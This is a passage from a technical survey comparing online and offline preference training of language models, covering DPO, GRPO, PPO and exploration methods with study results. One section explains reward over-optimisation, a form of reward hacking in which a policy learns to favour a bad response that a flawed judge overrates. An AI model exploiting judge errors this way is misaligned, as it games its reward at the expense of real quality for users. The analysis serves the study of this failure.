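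Lanchantin and colleagues tried two other losses on mathematics. GroupDPO, which averages the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct and an incorrect response to a problem, did about as well as DPO with one random pair. Adding GRPO's loss to GroupDPO's made no substantial difference either, although the added loss had a weight of only 0.01 or 0.001. Both results fit the earlier calculation, since GroupDPO and GRPO update the model in the same direction on a problem while the margins are small.

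The number of rollouts mattered more than the choice between the two losses. GRPO scored 55.7 on MATH-500 with four rollouts per problem, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with twelve.

The study's main limits are that it used a single starting model and kept GRPO strictly on-policy. The researchers did not run GRPO on older responses because its advantage covers a whole response, and the proof behind PPO's token-by-token probability ratios does not extend to whole-response advantages. Their results therefore don't show whether GRPO would tolerate an interval of 100 steps as well as DPO does.

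### Replaying the online data in a different order

Fresh data could help because it covers more kinds of responses, contains better responses, or matches what the policy currently does. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested these and other explanations using smaller models.

Most of the experiments used IPO's loss both online and offline. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled four public datasets in place of human raters. The datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. For online training, the researchers fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs and used it to label fresh responses from the policy. The policy and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters.

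Both kinds of training eventually made the policy worse as it moved away from the starting model, so the researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from that model. Online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness. It did so with one fixed setting, whereas the researchers searched over learning rates, values of β and training lengths for offline training.

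To test whether coverage explained the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run. Training a new copy of the model on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the copy starts from the same point and makes the same updates. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline. The responses, labels and loss were the same, but the policy did little better than with ordinary offline training. The exception was general chat, where shuffled data came close to the online result.

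On the other datasets, then, coverage alone cannot explain the gap, and the labels cannot either, since they were the same in both runs. Shuffling breaks the match between the policy and its training data, so the policy is trained on some responses long before it would produce them and on others long after it has stopped producing them. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the success of semi-online DPO.

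Shuffling also moves weak responses from the start of the run to the end, where they could make the final policy worse. To test whether response quality was the problem, the researchers sampled both responses of every pair from the final online policy and had the large preference model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly, leaving it much worse than the policy that generated the responses.

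Another test varied which models generated the two responses in each pair. Training worked better when at least one response came from the starting model than when both came from later online policies, even if those policies differed a lot from each other. The best stored data were therefore closest to what the model would have produced at the start of training.

Tang and colleagues also tried a non-contrastive loss, which trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair and ignores the worse one. Online training still did better than offline training on most datasets, again with general chat as the exception. But with this loss, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Old responses therefore seem to hurt more when the loss is contrastive. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of a response the policy no longer gives does little to correct its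 behaviour and can move probability to unrelated responses, as in likelihood displacement.

Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap, and did so faster with shuffled online data than with the original offline data. This suggests that coverage explains more of the gap in larger models. All of these models are small by current standards, and the study did not include a policy-gradient loss such as PPO's.

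### Ranking pairs and writing responses

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also rank pairs of responses by its implicit reward. Tang and colleagues found that offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly and online policies less than half, yet the online policies generated better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy on the pairs had little correlation with response quality.

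The same loss produces such different results because the two policies train on different pairs. An offline policy trains on the same pairs until it ranks them well, which it can do by making both responses less probable. In these experiments, the preferred responses in the dataset became less probable under both kinds of training, but more so offline. An online policy trains on its own responses, which change as it improves. It therefore learns to rank the responses it is currently likely to give, and this shifts probability towards better ones.

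The policies did no better than chance at ranking their own samples, even after online training. An optimal policy would rank them correctly, because its implicit reward puts responses in the same order as the true reward. All the trained policies were therefore far from the optimum, and the equivalence guarantees that they agree only at the optimum.

### When fresh samples help most

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) distinguish fresh sampling from a negative gradient, their term for explicitly pushing down the probability of some responses. PPO and DPO both have a negative gradient but differ in whether they sample fresh responses. Fine-tuning on good responses has no negative gradient, whether the responses are fresh or stored.

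The researchers first varied how fresh the data was in tasks where the best policy was known. In one task, the reward was highest for the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely gave. In another, it was highest for responses of about 203 tokens, the average length in the dataset. They sampled batches of 64 to 256 responses and always updated on 64 at a time, so the later updates on a large batch used slightly older responses.

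With PPO, smaller and fresher batches led to short responses faster. When the target was the average length, freshness made almost no difference. Fresh data had a larger advantage in a third version of the task, which also rewarded short responses but used preference data made up mostly of truncated responses that looked unlike the starting model's. In general, fresh samples matter when the best responses are rare under the starting policy, because training has to change the policy a lot and stored responses soon stop resembling its output.

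This could explain why freshness mattered more for instruction following than for mathematics in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. Athene-RM-8B favours long responses, so training against it makes the policy's responses steadily longer than they were at the start. In mathematics, DPO can only learn from problems that the model already solves some of the time. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody varied this factor alone.

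Tajwar and colleagues also distinguish training on old responses from training on the same response several times. PPO learned about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, probably because clipping removes responses that the policy has moved too far from. Fine-tuning on the best of several samples improved with a second pass but got worse with many. On a larger preference task with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, fresher batches again gave higher rewards, both for REINFORCE and for a method that only imitates good responses.

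To test the negative gradient, they compared methods on stored data alone. IPO learned faster than methods that only raise the probability of good responses. They conclude that fresh sampling and a negative gradient each help and that the benefits add up, especially when good responses are rare under the starting policy. A developer who switches from fine-tuning on good responses to DPO gains the negative gradient, and can then add fresh sampling by moving to online DPO, without adopting an RL loss.

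### PPO against DPO as people use them

The study by Xu and colleagues is the best-known case for PPO's superiority. It tests both offline DPO and an iterative version that trains in rounds on the model's own responses. The table shows their results for dialogue and safety with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and for programming with the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. The APPS figures are for the benchmark's introductory problems.

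| Measure | Before preference training | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward-model score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, problems solved in 5 attempts | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

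In dialogue, iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. The remainder may come from PPO's loss, but PPO also trained on more recent responses than iterative DPO did. In the safety task, iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but fell far behind on helpfulness, so training DPO on more recent responses did not remove every difference.

The programming results look worst for DPO and are also the hardest to interpret. On CodeContests, the offline DPO model trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and it ended up writing meaningless code. On APPS, the model wrote five programs per problem, but when none passed the tests, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the better response. The PPO model learned only from programs it had written itself. DPO's low scores may therefore reflect the origin of its data as much as its loss.

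A safety experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how much that origin matters. Offline DPO produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time when the starting model had never trained on responses from the preference dataset. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. The fine-tuning brought the model closer to the preference pairs, whereas Tang and colleagues improved offline training by choosing pairs that were already close to the model.

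PPO's settings had an even larger effect. The first version of PPO tested solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference policy to 44.4%. With the first version, PPO would have scored 16 points below iterative DPO instead of 10 points above it.

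### Where offline training does well

The usefulness of fresh responses depends on how well they are labelled. Zhang and colleagues compared offline DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO, using Pythia-2.8B and the same initial preference data. A preference model fitted to this data labelled the new responses. They then repeated the experiment with a share of the original labels flipped. The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred responses in the dataset.

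| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO got worse in every round, falling from 19.3% to 12.8% and then 11.3%. The preference model labels new samples from the policy throughout training, so a bad preference model can do more damage than a fixed dataset can. However, labels are close to random at a 45% flip rate, and iterative DPO still had a small lead at 30%.

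Another reason to train offline is to save money and time, particularly for agents that use tools. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained *OffSeeker*, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer difficult questions by searching the web. When they tried GRPO on a similar model, each step took 20 to 30 minutes, and 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees. They instead trained OffSeeker with supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 stored search sessions by proprietary models, then with offline DPO on 21,000 preference pairs.

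OffSeeker scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of web research in Chinese, compared with 25.5 for WebSailor-32B, which is four times as large and was trained with online RL. It scored higher than WebExplorer-8B, an RL-trained model of the same size, on three of six tests and lower on the other three. Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong research agents do not need online RL.

The model in OffSeeker wrote both responses in every preference pair. After supervised fine-tuning, it made several attempts at each question, an LLM scored them, and the researchers paired the two best with the two worst. Because this data starts out on-policy, it is the kind of offline data that worked best for Tang and colleagues. OffSeeker therefore shows that one round of a model's own responses can be enough to improve the model, but it is not evidence that developers can ignore where responses come from.

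The OffSeeker results also don't show that DPO can replace RL at the same stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of OffSeeker's performance, and DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points on the six tests. RL added 7 to 16 points to another agent, WebSailor-v2, but almost nothing to DeepDive-9B on two of three tests. These agents had different starting models and data, and Zhou and colleagues did not run GRPO to completion on their own model. They also report search costs of zero for OffSeeker, which leaves out the live searches that produced its stored sessions.

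### Forgetting

Fresh sampling could also affect what a model forgets while it learns something new. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that models trained with online RL forget less. If sampling from the current policy is the cause, online DPO should have the same advantage and offline DPO should not.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that training a model on its own responses does not by itself prevent forgetting. Online DPO on WildChat prompts lowered the starting model's MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. A model that had first reached 58.7 through online DPO on mathematics fell to 33.3 after further training on WildChat. In both cases the model learned from its own responses, but a reward model for general chat judged them, and no program checked mathematical answers. When the researchers mixed both kinds of prompt in every batch, the model scored 57.3 on MATH-500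 and did slightly better on the chat tests than after training on WildChat alone.

They did not repeat this experiment with offline DPO or GRPO, so those methods might cause either more or less forgetting. A direct test would train one model with each method until all the models did equally well on the new task, then compare their scores on the old tasks.

### How large each effect is

The grid below sorts the experiments by the loss and the age of the responses.

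| Loss | Stored responses | Refreshed at intervals | Fresh at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (DPO, IPO) | Lanchantin, Tang, Tajwar, Xu, Zhang, Zhou and their colleagues | Lanchantin, Xu, Zhang and their colleagues | Lanchantin, Tang and their colleagues |
| Policy gradient (PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE) | Empty | Tajwar and colleagues, with slightly old batches | Lanchantin, Tajwar, Xu and their colleagues |
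| Imitation of good responses | Tang, Tajwar and their colleagues | Tajwar and colleagues | Tang, Tajwar and their colleagues |

Training on fresh responses has a large effect when the loss is contrastive. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO achieved just over half of online DPO's improvement on MATH-500 and about two-fifths of its improvement on AlpacaEval. Tang and colleagues also found that online training did better with IPO, and Swamy and colleagues found the same in controlled runs with DPO. Refreshing the responses every 5 to 100 steps usually worked about as well as sampling new ones at every step.

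The choice of loss has a smaller effect when the responses are fresh. The difference was less than one point on MATH-500 and the NuminaMath test. On instruction following, it was between 4 and 8 points, and which loss scored higher varied. These figures come from one study of one model, and the study's mathematics runs used a version of DPO unusually close to GRPO.

The missing experiment, a policy-gradient loss trained on stored data, matters because the losses may differ most there. Tang and colleagues left PPO out partly because it was unclear how to optimise its loss offline. DPO gives each pair less weight as the model learns to prefer the chosen response, and a policy gradient without clipping would lack that weighting on stored pairs. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting from DPO, the model could degenerate. If GRPO failed in a similar way on stored pairs, it would be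 nearly interchangeable with DPO on fresh data but quite different on stored data.

The experiments also leave out large reasoning models. Lanchantin and colleagues' direct comparison of online DPO with GRPO used an 8-billion-parameter model and limited mathematics solutions to 2,048 tokens. Much longer solutions take longer to generate, and the probability of a whole response can change far more between refreshes, so both the value of fresh data and the safe refresh interval could differ.

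## Whether sampling from the model counts as exploration

Fresh responses helped in most of those experiments, possibly because of exploration, which in RL means trying actions whose value is still unknown. If only RL explores, that could be the fundamental difference between it and contrastive training. But *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passive from deliberate exploration. Passive exploration draws responses from the current policy without encouraging novel ones. Deliberate exploration favours responses whose value is uncertain, because judging them would be most informative. In their usual form, PPO, GRPO and online DPO explore only passively.

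### What passive exploration misses

Neither GRPO nor online DPO is likely to learn from a response with a near-zero probability, because it will almost never appear in a batch. At a pass rate of 1%, about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts and 2% of pairs contain a correct one, but at a pass rate of one in a million, only about one group of 16 in 62,500 does. Without a correct rollout, neither loss provides a training signal, so the choice between them makes no difference.

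The pass rate on such a prompt can still rise indirectly, because all prompts share the model's parameters and training on easier problems may make a correct answer to a hard one more likely. Once the pass rate has risen from one in a million to 1%, groups of 16 regularly contain correct rollouts, and the policy can learn from the hard problem itself. Neither GRPO nor online DPO is designed to bring this about, and whether it happens depends on which problems the developer includes and how well the network generalises.

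### Eight pairs or one group of sixteen

Wu and colleagues, who found that GRPO works almost as well with two rollouts as with 16, had to answer the objection that two rollouts explore hard questions too little. They prove that eight rounds of two rollouts are at least as likely to find a correct answer as one round of 16. If the pass rate is p₀ at the start and p_i in round i, the two probabilities are

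one round of 16: 1 − (1 − p₀)¹⁶

eight rounds of two: 1 − (1 − p₀)² · (1 − p₁)² · … · (1 − p₇)²

Eight pairs sampled over eight rounds of training, one pair per round, are at least as likely to include a correct answer as 16 samples from the initial model if the pass rate never falls below its initial value, p₀. With a constant pass rate of 1%, both probabilities are 15%. If training doubles the pass rate after four rounds, the probability for the eight pairs rises to 21%, and if training halves it, the probability falls to 11%.

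The proof is correct, but it assumes an equal number of rollouts, which the main experiment did not have. Both versions went through the questions ten times, so the two-rollout version made 20 attempts at each question and the 16-rollout version made 160. At a constant pass rate of 1%, the chance of finding at least one correct answer is 18% with 20 attempts and 80% with 160. Wu and colleagues also suggest that two-rollout GRPO may do better on hard questions because it updates the policy more often, but in their main runs it made fewer updates.

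The other assumption, that the pass rate never falls, is plausible for the average question but less so for a hard one. Training can raise a model's average accuracy while making some rare correct answers rarer. The proposition also covers only how often training finds a correct answer, not how much the policy learns from it. A single correct rollout in a group of 16 has an advantage of about 3.9, while one in a pair has an advantage of 1.

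The results are mixed on AIME 2025, the hardest of the five tests for most of the models. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32).

| Starting model | Training questions | Before training | 2 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 22.3 | 32.9 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO-Math-17k | 22.3 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
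| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 25.2 | 38.9 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-Math-17k | 25.2 | 33.0 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 42.8 | 46.8 | 56.4 |

Groups of 16 did better in four of the five cases, by 2.3 points on average over all five. The test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so this is weak evidence that larger groups explore better. The evidence is also indirect, because the test contains new problems. A more direct measure would be how many hard training questions each version ever answered correctly.

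A developer can also sample extra rollouts only where they are needed. Wu and colleagues had two-rollout GRPO sample again whenever both rollouts got the same reward. In a longer run on MATH, this version outperformed standard 16-rollout GRPO and took less time.

### A contrastive loss with an exploration bonus

Xie and colleagues prove that passive exploration can fail badly even in a problem with one prompt and two responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy with which online DPO is likely to stay at least 1/8 below the best value of the KL-penalised objective J for

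½ · exp( 1/(8β) )

rounds, with one preference pair per round. This is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01. They point out that PPO has the same problem, even though it samples from the current policy.

Suppose that response A has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, while B has a reward of 0. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies A's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so it gives A 99.8% of the time. But online DPO starts from the reference policy, where only about one sampled pair in 500,000 contains A. The other pairs compare B with itself, so they provide no training signal. A small β therefore allows the optimum to be far from the reference, but it doesn't help the policy reach that optimum.

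Their method, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), adds a single term to online DPO. Each round has four steps.

1. Sample one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy.
2. Get a preference label for the pair and add the pair to the dataset.
3. Find the policy that minimises the loss below over all the pairs collected so far.
4. Use this policy in the next round.

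L_XPO = α Σ_i log π(ỹ_i | x_i) − Σ_i log σ(m_i)

The first sum is the exploration bonus, whose strength is α, and the second is the DPO loss. The bonus lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy tends to give, which leaves more probability for others. In the example, ỹ is almost always B, so the bonus raises A's probability until A appears in a pair. The DPO loss then raises it further if people prefer A and lowers it if they don't.

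This is a form of optimism, a standard exploration principle in RL, in which the learner acts on the most favourable view that fits the data. The connection comes from the formula for the optimal policy, which gives

β log π*(ỹ | x) = r(x, ỹ) + β log π_ref(ỹ | x) − β log Z(x).

The last term, β log Z(x), is also the highest value of J that any policy can reach on the prompt. If a response's reward and reference probability are held fixed, a policy that makes the response less probable implies a higher achievable value, and therefore that better responses exist elsewhere. Sampling from that policy tests whether they do.

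XPO's bonus can favour a policy that would be a bad choice for offline training. In the earlier example with three responses, the only data was a preference for A over B, and two policies had the same DPO loss. One gave A 89% of the time, and the other gave the untested C 90% of the time. The average log-probability of a reference response is −1.55 under the first policy and −3.17 under the second. XPO's bonus favours the lower value, and so the policy that mostly gives C. Choosing that policy is reasonable only if someone is about to judge C, because otherwise training ends with a model that mostly gives an untested response.

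Xie and colleagues prove that XPO comes within ε of the best value of J after a number of comparisons proportional to

C_cov · log|Π| / ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the range of the rewards. |Π| is the number of policies that the network can express, and C_cov, the coverability, is the best coverage constant that any sampling distribution could achieve. In the example with A and B, sampling each half the time covers every policy to within a factor of two, so C_cov is at most 2, whereas the constant for the reference policy can be as large as a million. The formula also contains no exp(1/β).

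The guarantee is less useful for a language model than this example suggests. C_cov can be as large as the number of possible responses unless the network's policies have a lot in common. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with two responses per prompt. The model trained with XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the one trained with iterative DPO without the bonus. These gains of about two points are inconclusive because, as the researchers report, a different random seed can change the scores by 3 to 4 points.

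Even so, XPO shows that a contrastive loss can include a term for deliberate exploration, without a separate reward model or a policy gradient. Standard GRPO and PPO have no such term. A developer can add deliberate exploration to either kind of training, so it does not distinguish them.

### When greedy sampling is enough

Other theorists argue that deliberate exploration is often unnecessary. They study greedy methods, which fit a reward to the comparisons so far and sample from the optimal policy for that reward, with no bonus for uncertainty. They usually measure performance by regret, which is how far each round's policy falls short of the optimum, summed over all rounds.

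Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that the regret of a greedy method grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, every optimal policy makes each response at least exp(−1/β) times as probable as the reference does, so greedy sampling never abandons a response completely. For general preferences, which include Bradley–Terry as a special case, their bound is proportional to

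exp(1/β) · d · log(N · T/δ),

where T is the number of rounds, N the number of candidate preference models, d a measure of their complexity and δ the allowed chance of failure. The factor exp(1/β) is about 2.7 for β = 1 and 485 million for β = 0.05. The bound is therefore compatible with Xie and colleagues' example, where greedy sampling needs a number of rounds exponential in 1/β.

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) argues that regret on the KL-penalised objective makes greedy methods look slower than they are. A learner may already rank the best response first while its policy's probabilities are still slightly wrong, and each error adds to the regret. Kang therefore evaluates only the response that the learned reward ranks highest. On this measure, total regret for both online RLHF and online DPO stays below a constant however long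 training lasts.

The proof assumes that, for every prompt, the best response beats all others by some minimum margin, and that the learner's set of candidate rewards includes the true one. Kang defends the minimum margin by arguing that people often cannot distinguish responses of nearly equal quality.

However, the constant in Kang's theorem can be very large. It comes mostly from the number of rounds the learner may need before it reliably finds the best response. For pairs of responses with rewards between −B and B, the bound on this number contains the factor exp(8B/β). With B = 1, that factor is about 3,000 for β = 1 and more than 10⁶⁹ for β = 0.05. The bound is even larger if the reference policy rarely gives the best response, because comparisons then contain little information about that response.

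Kang's simulation avoids this difficulty by using six possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy. Over 50 runs, greedy learning almost always identified the best response well before round 100, and online DPO and online RLHF performed almost identically. Because no response was rare, the simulation does not test whether greedy methods can find a rare one.

A revised version of the paper adds a theorem for offline training. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, the average error on this measure falls exponentially as the dataset grows. So offline methods also do well on the measure used to defend greedy online methods. The measure also assumes that someone can pick out the top-ranked response, but a language model has to generate a response before a developer can choose it.

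The theorems therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Greedy sampling is enough when good responses are reasonably probable from the start, but deliberate exploration can require far fewer samples when they are not. A pretrained model already gives good answers to many prompts, which may be why simple online methods work well.

### Extending what a model can solve or sharpening it

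If passive exploration rarely finds improbable solutions, RL with verifiable rewards might mostly make a model better at problems it could already sometimes solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning by comparing models' pass@k before and after RL. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

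The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. With 32-billion-parameter models on Minerva, the starting model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Six RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training does not create new reasoning abilities and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

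An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Before training, a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and the other in 2%. After training, the pass rates are 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 26% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%, because the model now rarely solves the harder problem even in 128 attempts. *It Takes Two* reports a milder case. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with two rollouts raised its mean accuracy on AMC 2023 from 38% to 65%, while pass@32 fell from 85% to 82%. But pass@32 doesn't always fall, since training the same model on DAPO-Math-17k raised it to 92%.

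A model with enough attempts might also reach correct answers through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a pass rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the starting model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model to 23 of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain the result there.

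Whether RL creates new abilities is partly a matter of definition, because a language model gives every response some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough attempts, even random tokens would solve every problem. Suppose training raises the pass rate on a problem from one in a million to 1%. One could call this sharpening, since the starting model could already produce the solution, but someone who sampled that model a few hundred times would almost certainly not have seen it. A claim about what a model can solve therefore needs to specify the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and they suggest that longer training, better exploration or tasks with many steps might give a different result.

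*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite view for training with a curriculum, which gives a model problems it can sometimes solve before harder ones. This could extend the range of problems the model can solve by raising its pass rate on the hard ones before it trains on them.

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied the narrowing in formal theorem proving, where the program Lean checks every step of a proof. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 proofs for each. The trained model did better than the original when given up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when given several hundred.

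Their explanation starts from the formula pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the pass rate. Suppose that training raises every pass rate by 20%. At an initial pass rate of 1/2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60% and pass@512 stays at about 100%. At an initial pass rate of 1/512, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Improving performance with many attempts therefore means making rare correct proofs more probable. When He and colleagues ranked each theorem's correct proofs by their initial probability, they found that GRPO had usually raised the probability of the most common ones but hardly ever that of the rarest. GRPO's objective doesn't favour common proofs, and they suspect that the optimiser causes this preference.

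Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, lowers the reward of a correct proof according to how probable it is compared with the other rollouts:

r_i = R_i · [ 1 − 0.25 · (G − rank_i)/G ]

R_i is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, G is the group size, and rank_i is 0 for the most probable rollout in the group. With 32 rollouts, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable and about 0.99 if it is the least probable, while incorrect proofs still get 0. He and colleagues also found that a second update on each batch helps, because clipping stops reinforcing common proofs first, so later steps reinforce the rare ones.

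They counted how many of the 9,600 theorems each version proved at least once during training. Because each version attempted each theorem in only one group of 32, the count measures what the policy could find before it had trained on that theorem.

| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO with the unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
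| GRPO with the unlikeliness reward, two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The unlikeliness reward greatly improved performance with many attempts per theorem but slightly reduced it with one or two. The last three versions also had a KL penalty five times as strong as in the plain GRPO run. He and colleagues report that the stronger penalty helped prevent narrowing but did little to improve results on its own. Nearly all the theorems came from a set that earlier researchers had found to be provable, so the experiment shows little about how many entirely new problems the method could solve.

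The unlikeliness reward preserves rare solutions that sampling has found, but it cannot reinforce one that never appears. It does less than XPO's bonus is meant to do, although it can keep the policy varied enough to find more solutions later. The same idea would work in online DPO if the developer chose the least probable correct response as the preferred one in each pair.

Stored responses can also include ones the policy would never sample. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's responses, can extend the range of problems the weaker model solves. However, contrastive losses often work poorly on data from other sources. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline training worked best on responses close to the starting model's own.

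### Sampling also finds errors in the reward

The process that finds rare good responses also finds rare bad ones that the judge overrates. Over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking, happens when further training raises the judge's score but lowers the true quality of the responses.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives a good response A 50% of the time, a mediocre response B 49.9% and a bad response C 0.1%. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, but the judge mistakenly scores C as 2. The table shows the optimal policies for the judge's scores at different strengths of the KL penalty.

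| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of C | Judge's average score | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 73% | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| β = 0.3 | 92% | 5% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| β = 0.2 | 77% | 23% | 1.22 | 0.54 |
| β = 0.1 | 2% | 98% | 1.98 | −0.96 |

The judge's score keeps rising as the penalty weakens, while the true reward rises and then collapses. The policies that are optimal for RL at each penalty strength are also optimal for DPO if the preference labels follow the judge's scores, so sharing the same optima does not prevent over-optimisation.

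The two methods do differ in how they encounter the error. At the start, about 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain a C. In a group with one C, eight As and seven Bs, GRPO gives C an advantage of 2.3 and each A only 0.6. C then becomes more common in later groups and gets reinforced again. Online DPO also reinforces C repeatedly if it pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Offline DPO on 10,000 pairs from the reference policy gets only about 20 Cs, and training does not make them more common in the data. But if the pairs contain no Cs, nothing in the loss prevents C's probability from rising as a side effect of training on A and B.

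Offline training is therefore not automatically safer. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, both kinds of training eventually over-optimised, but online training reached a higher peak first, even though its judge had learned from the same preference pairs. A bad enough judge can reverse this advantage, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' runs with 45% of the labels flipped.

Some verifiable rewards reduce the risk more than others. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, but a rule that checks only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Yue and colleagues found such cases among the hard AIME 2024 problems, where the trained model reached the correct answer on six but gave a valid solution to only four.

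Deliberate exploration could make over-optimisation worse, because a learned judge is least reliable on responses unlike those in the data. XPO's guarantee assumes that the labels on new responses reflect the true reward. If the judge is flawed, XPO's exploration bonus could help the policy find overrated responses sooner, and the small values of β that make exploration worthwhile would also let the policy concentrate on those responses.

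## The view that the separate judge makes the difference

Training on fresh samples usually requires a judge, because nobody has labelled the new responses. On the third view, the important step is obtaining that judge. A developer trains a reward model or writes a rule, uses it to label new responses, and can then update the policy with PPO, GRPO or DPO's loss. Offline DPO uses no separate judge. Swamy and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. After proving that the two approaches share an optimum under matched conditions, they ran experiments to find out why the results still differ.

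### Offline and online runs with the same loss

The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts. Every run used DPO's loss with the same settings, and models of the same size started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. Offline DPO trained on about 93,000 stored pairs of summaries from various models, with labels showing which summary people preferred. The reward model was another copy of the checkpoint with one added linear layer, trained on the same pairs. For online DPO, the researchers sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained the policy with the highest-ranked summary as the preferred response and the lowest-ranked as the rejected one.

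The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to one written by a person, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | Not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

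With equal numbers of updates, online DPO beat offline DPO by 6.4 points on the smaller model and 5.9 on the larger one. The reward model also improved a policy that had already trained on the same preferences. A round of online DPO added 9.6 points to the smaller offline DPO model, while a second epoch of offline DPO added only 2.5. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies on fit to the preference data combined with a KL penalty. The online round improved this score too, so the gain does not depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

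"Online" here means only that the researchers sampled the responses from the policy they were about to train. They sampled them all once and never refreshed them, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs. The "online" runs therefore provide little evidence about refreshing, and they change both the source of the responses and the source of the labels at once.

### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues reject

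One explanation for the gap is that feedback on a policy's own responses is valuable in itself, as Tang and colleagues concluded. Swamy and colleagues reply with their information argument, but that only shows what offline training could achieve in principle, and a real training run may not extract all the information in its data.

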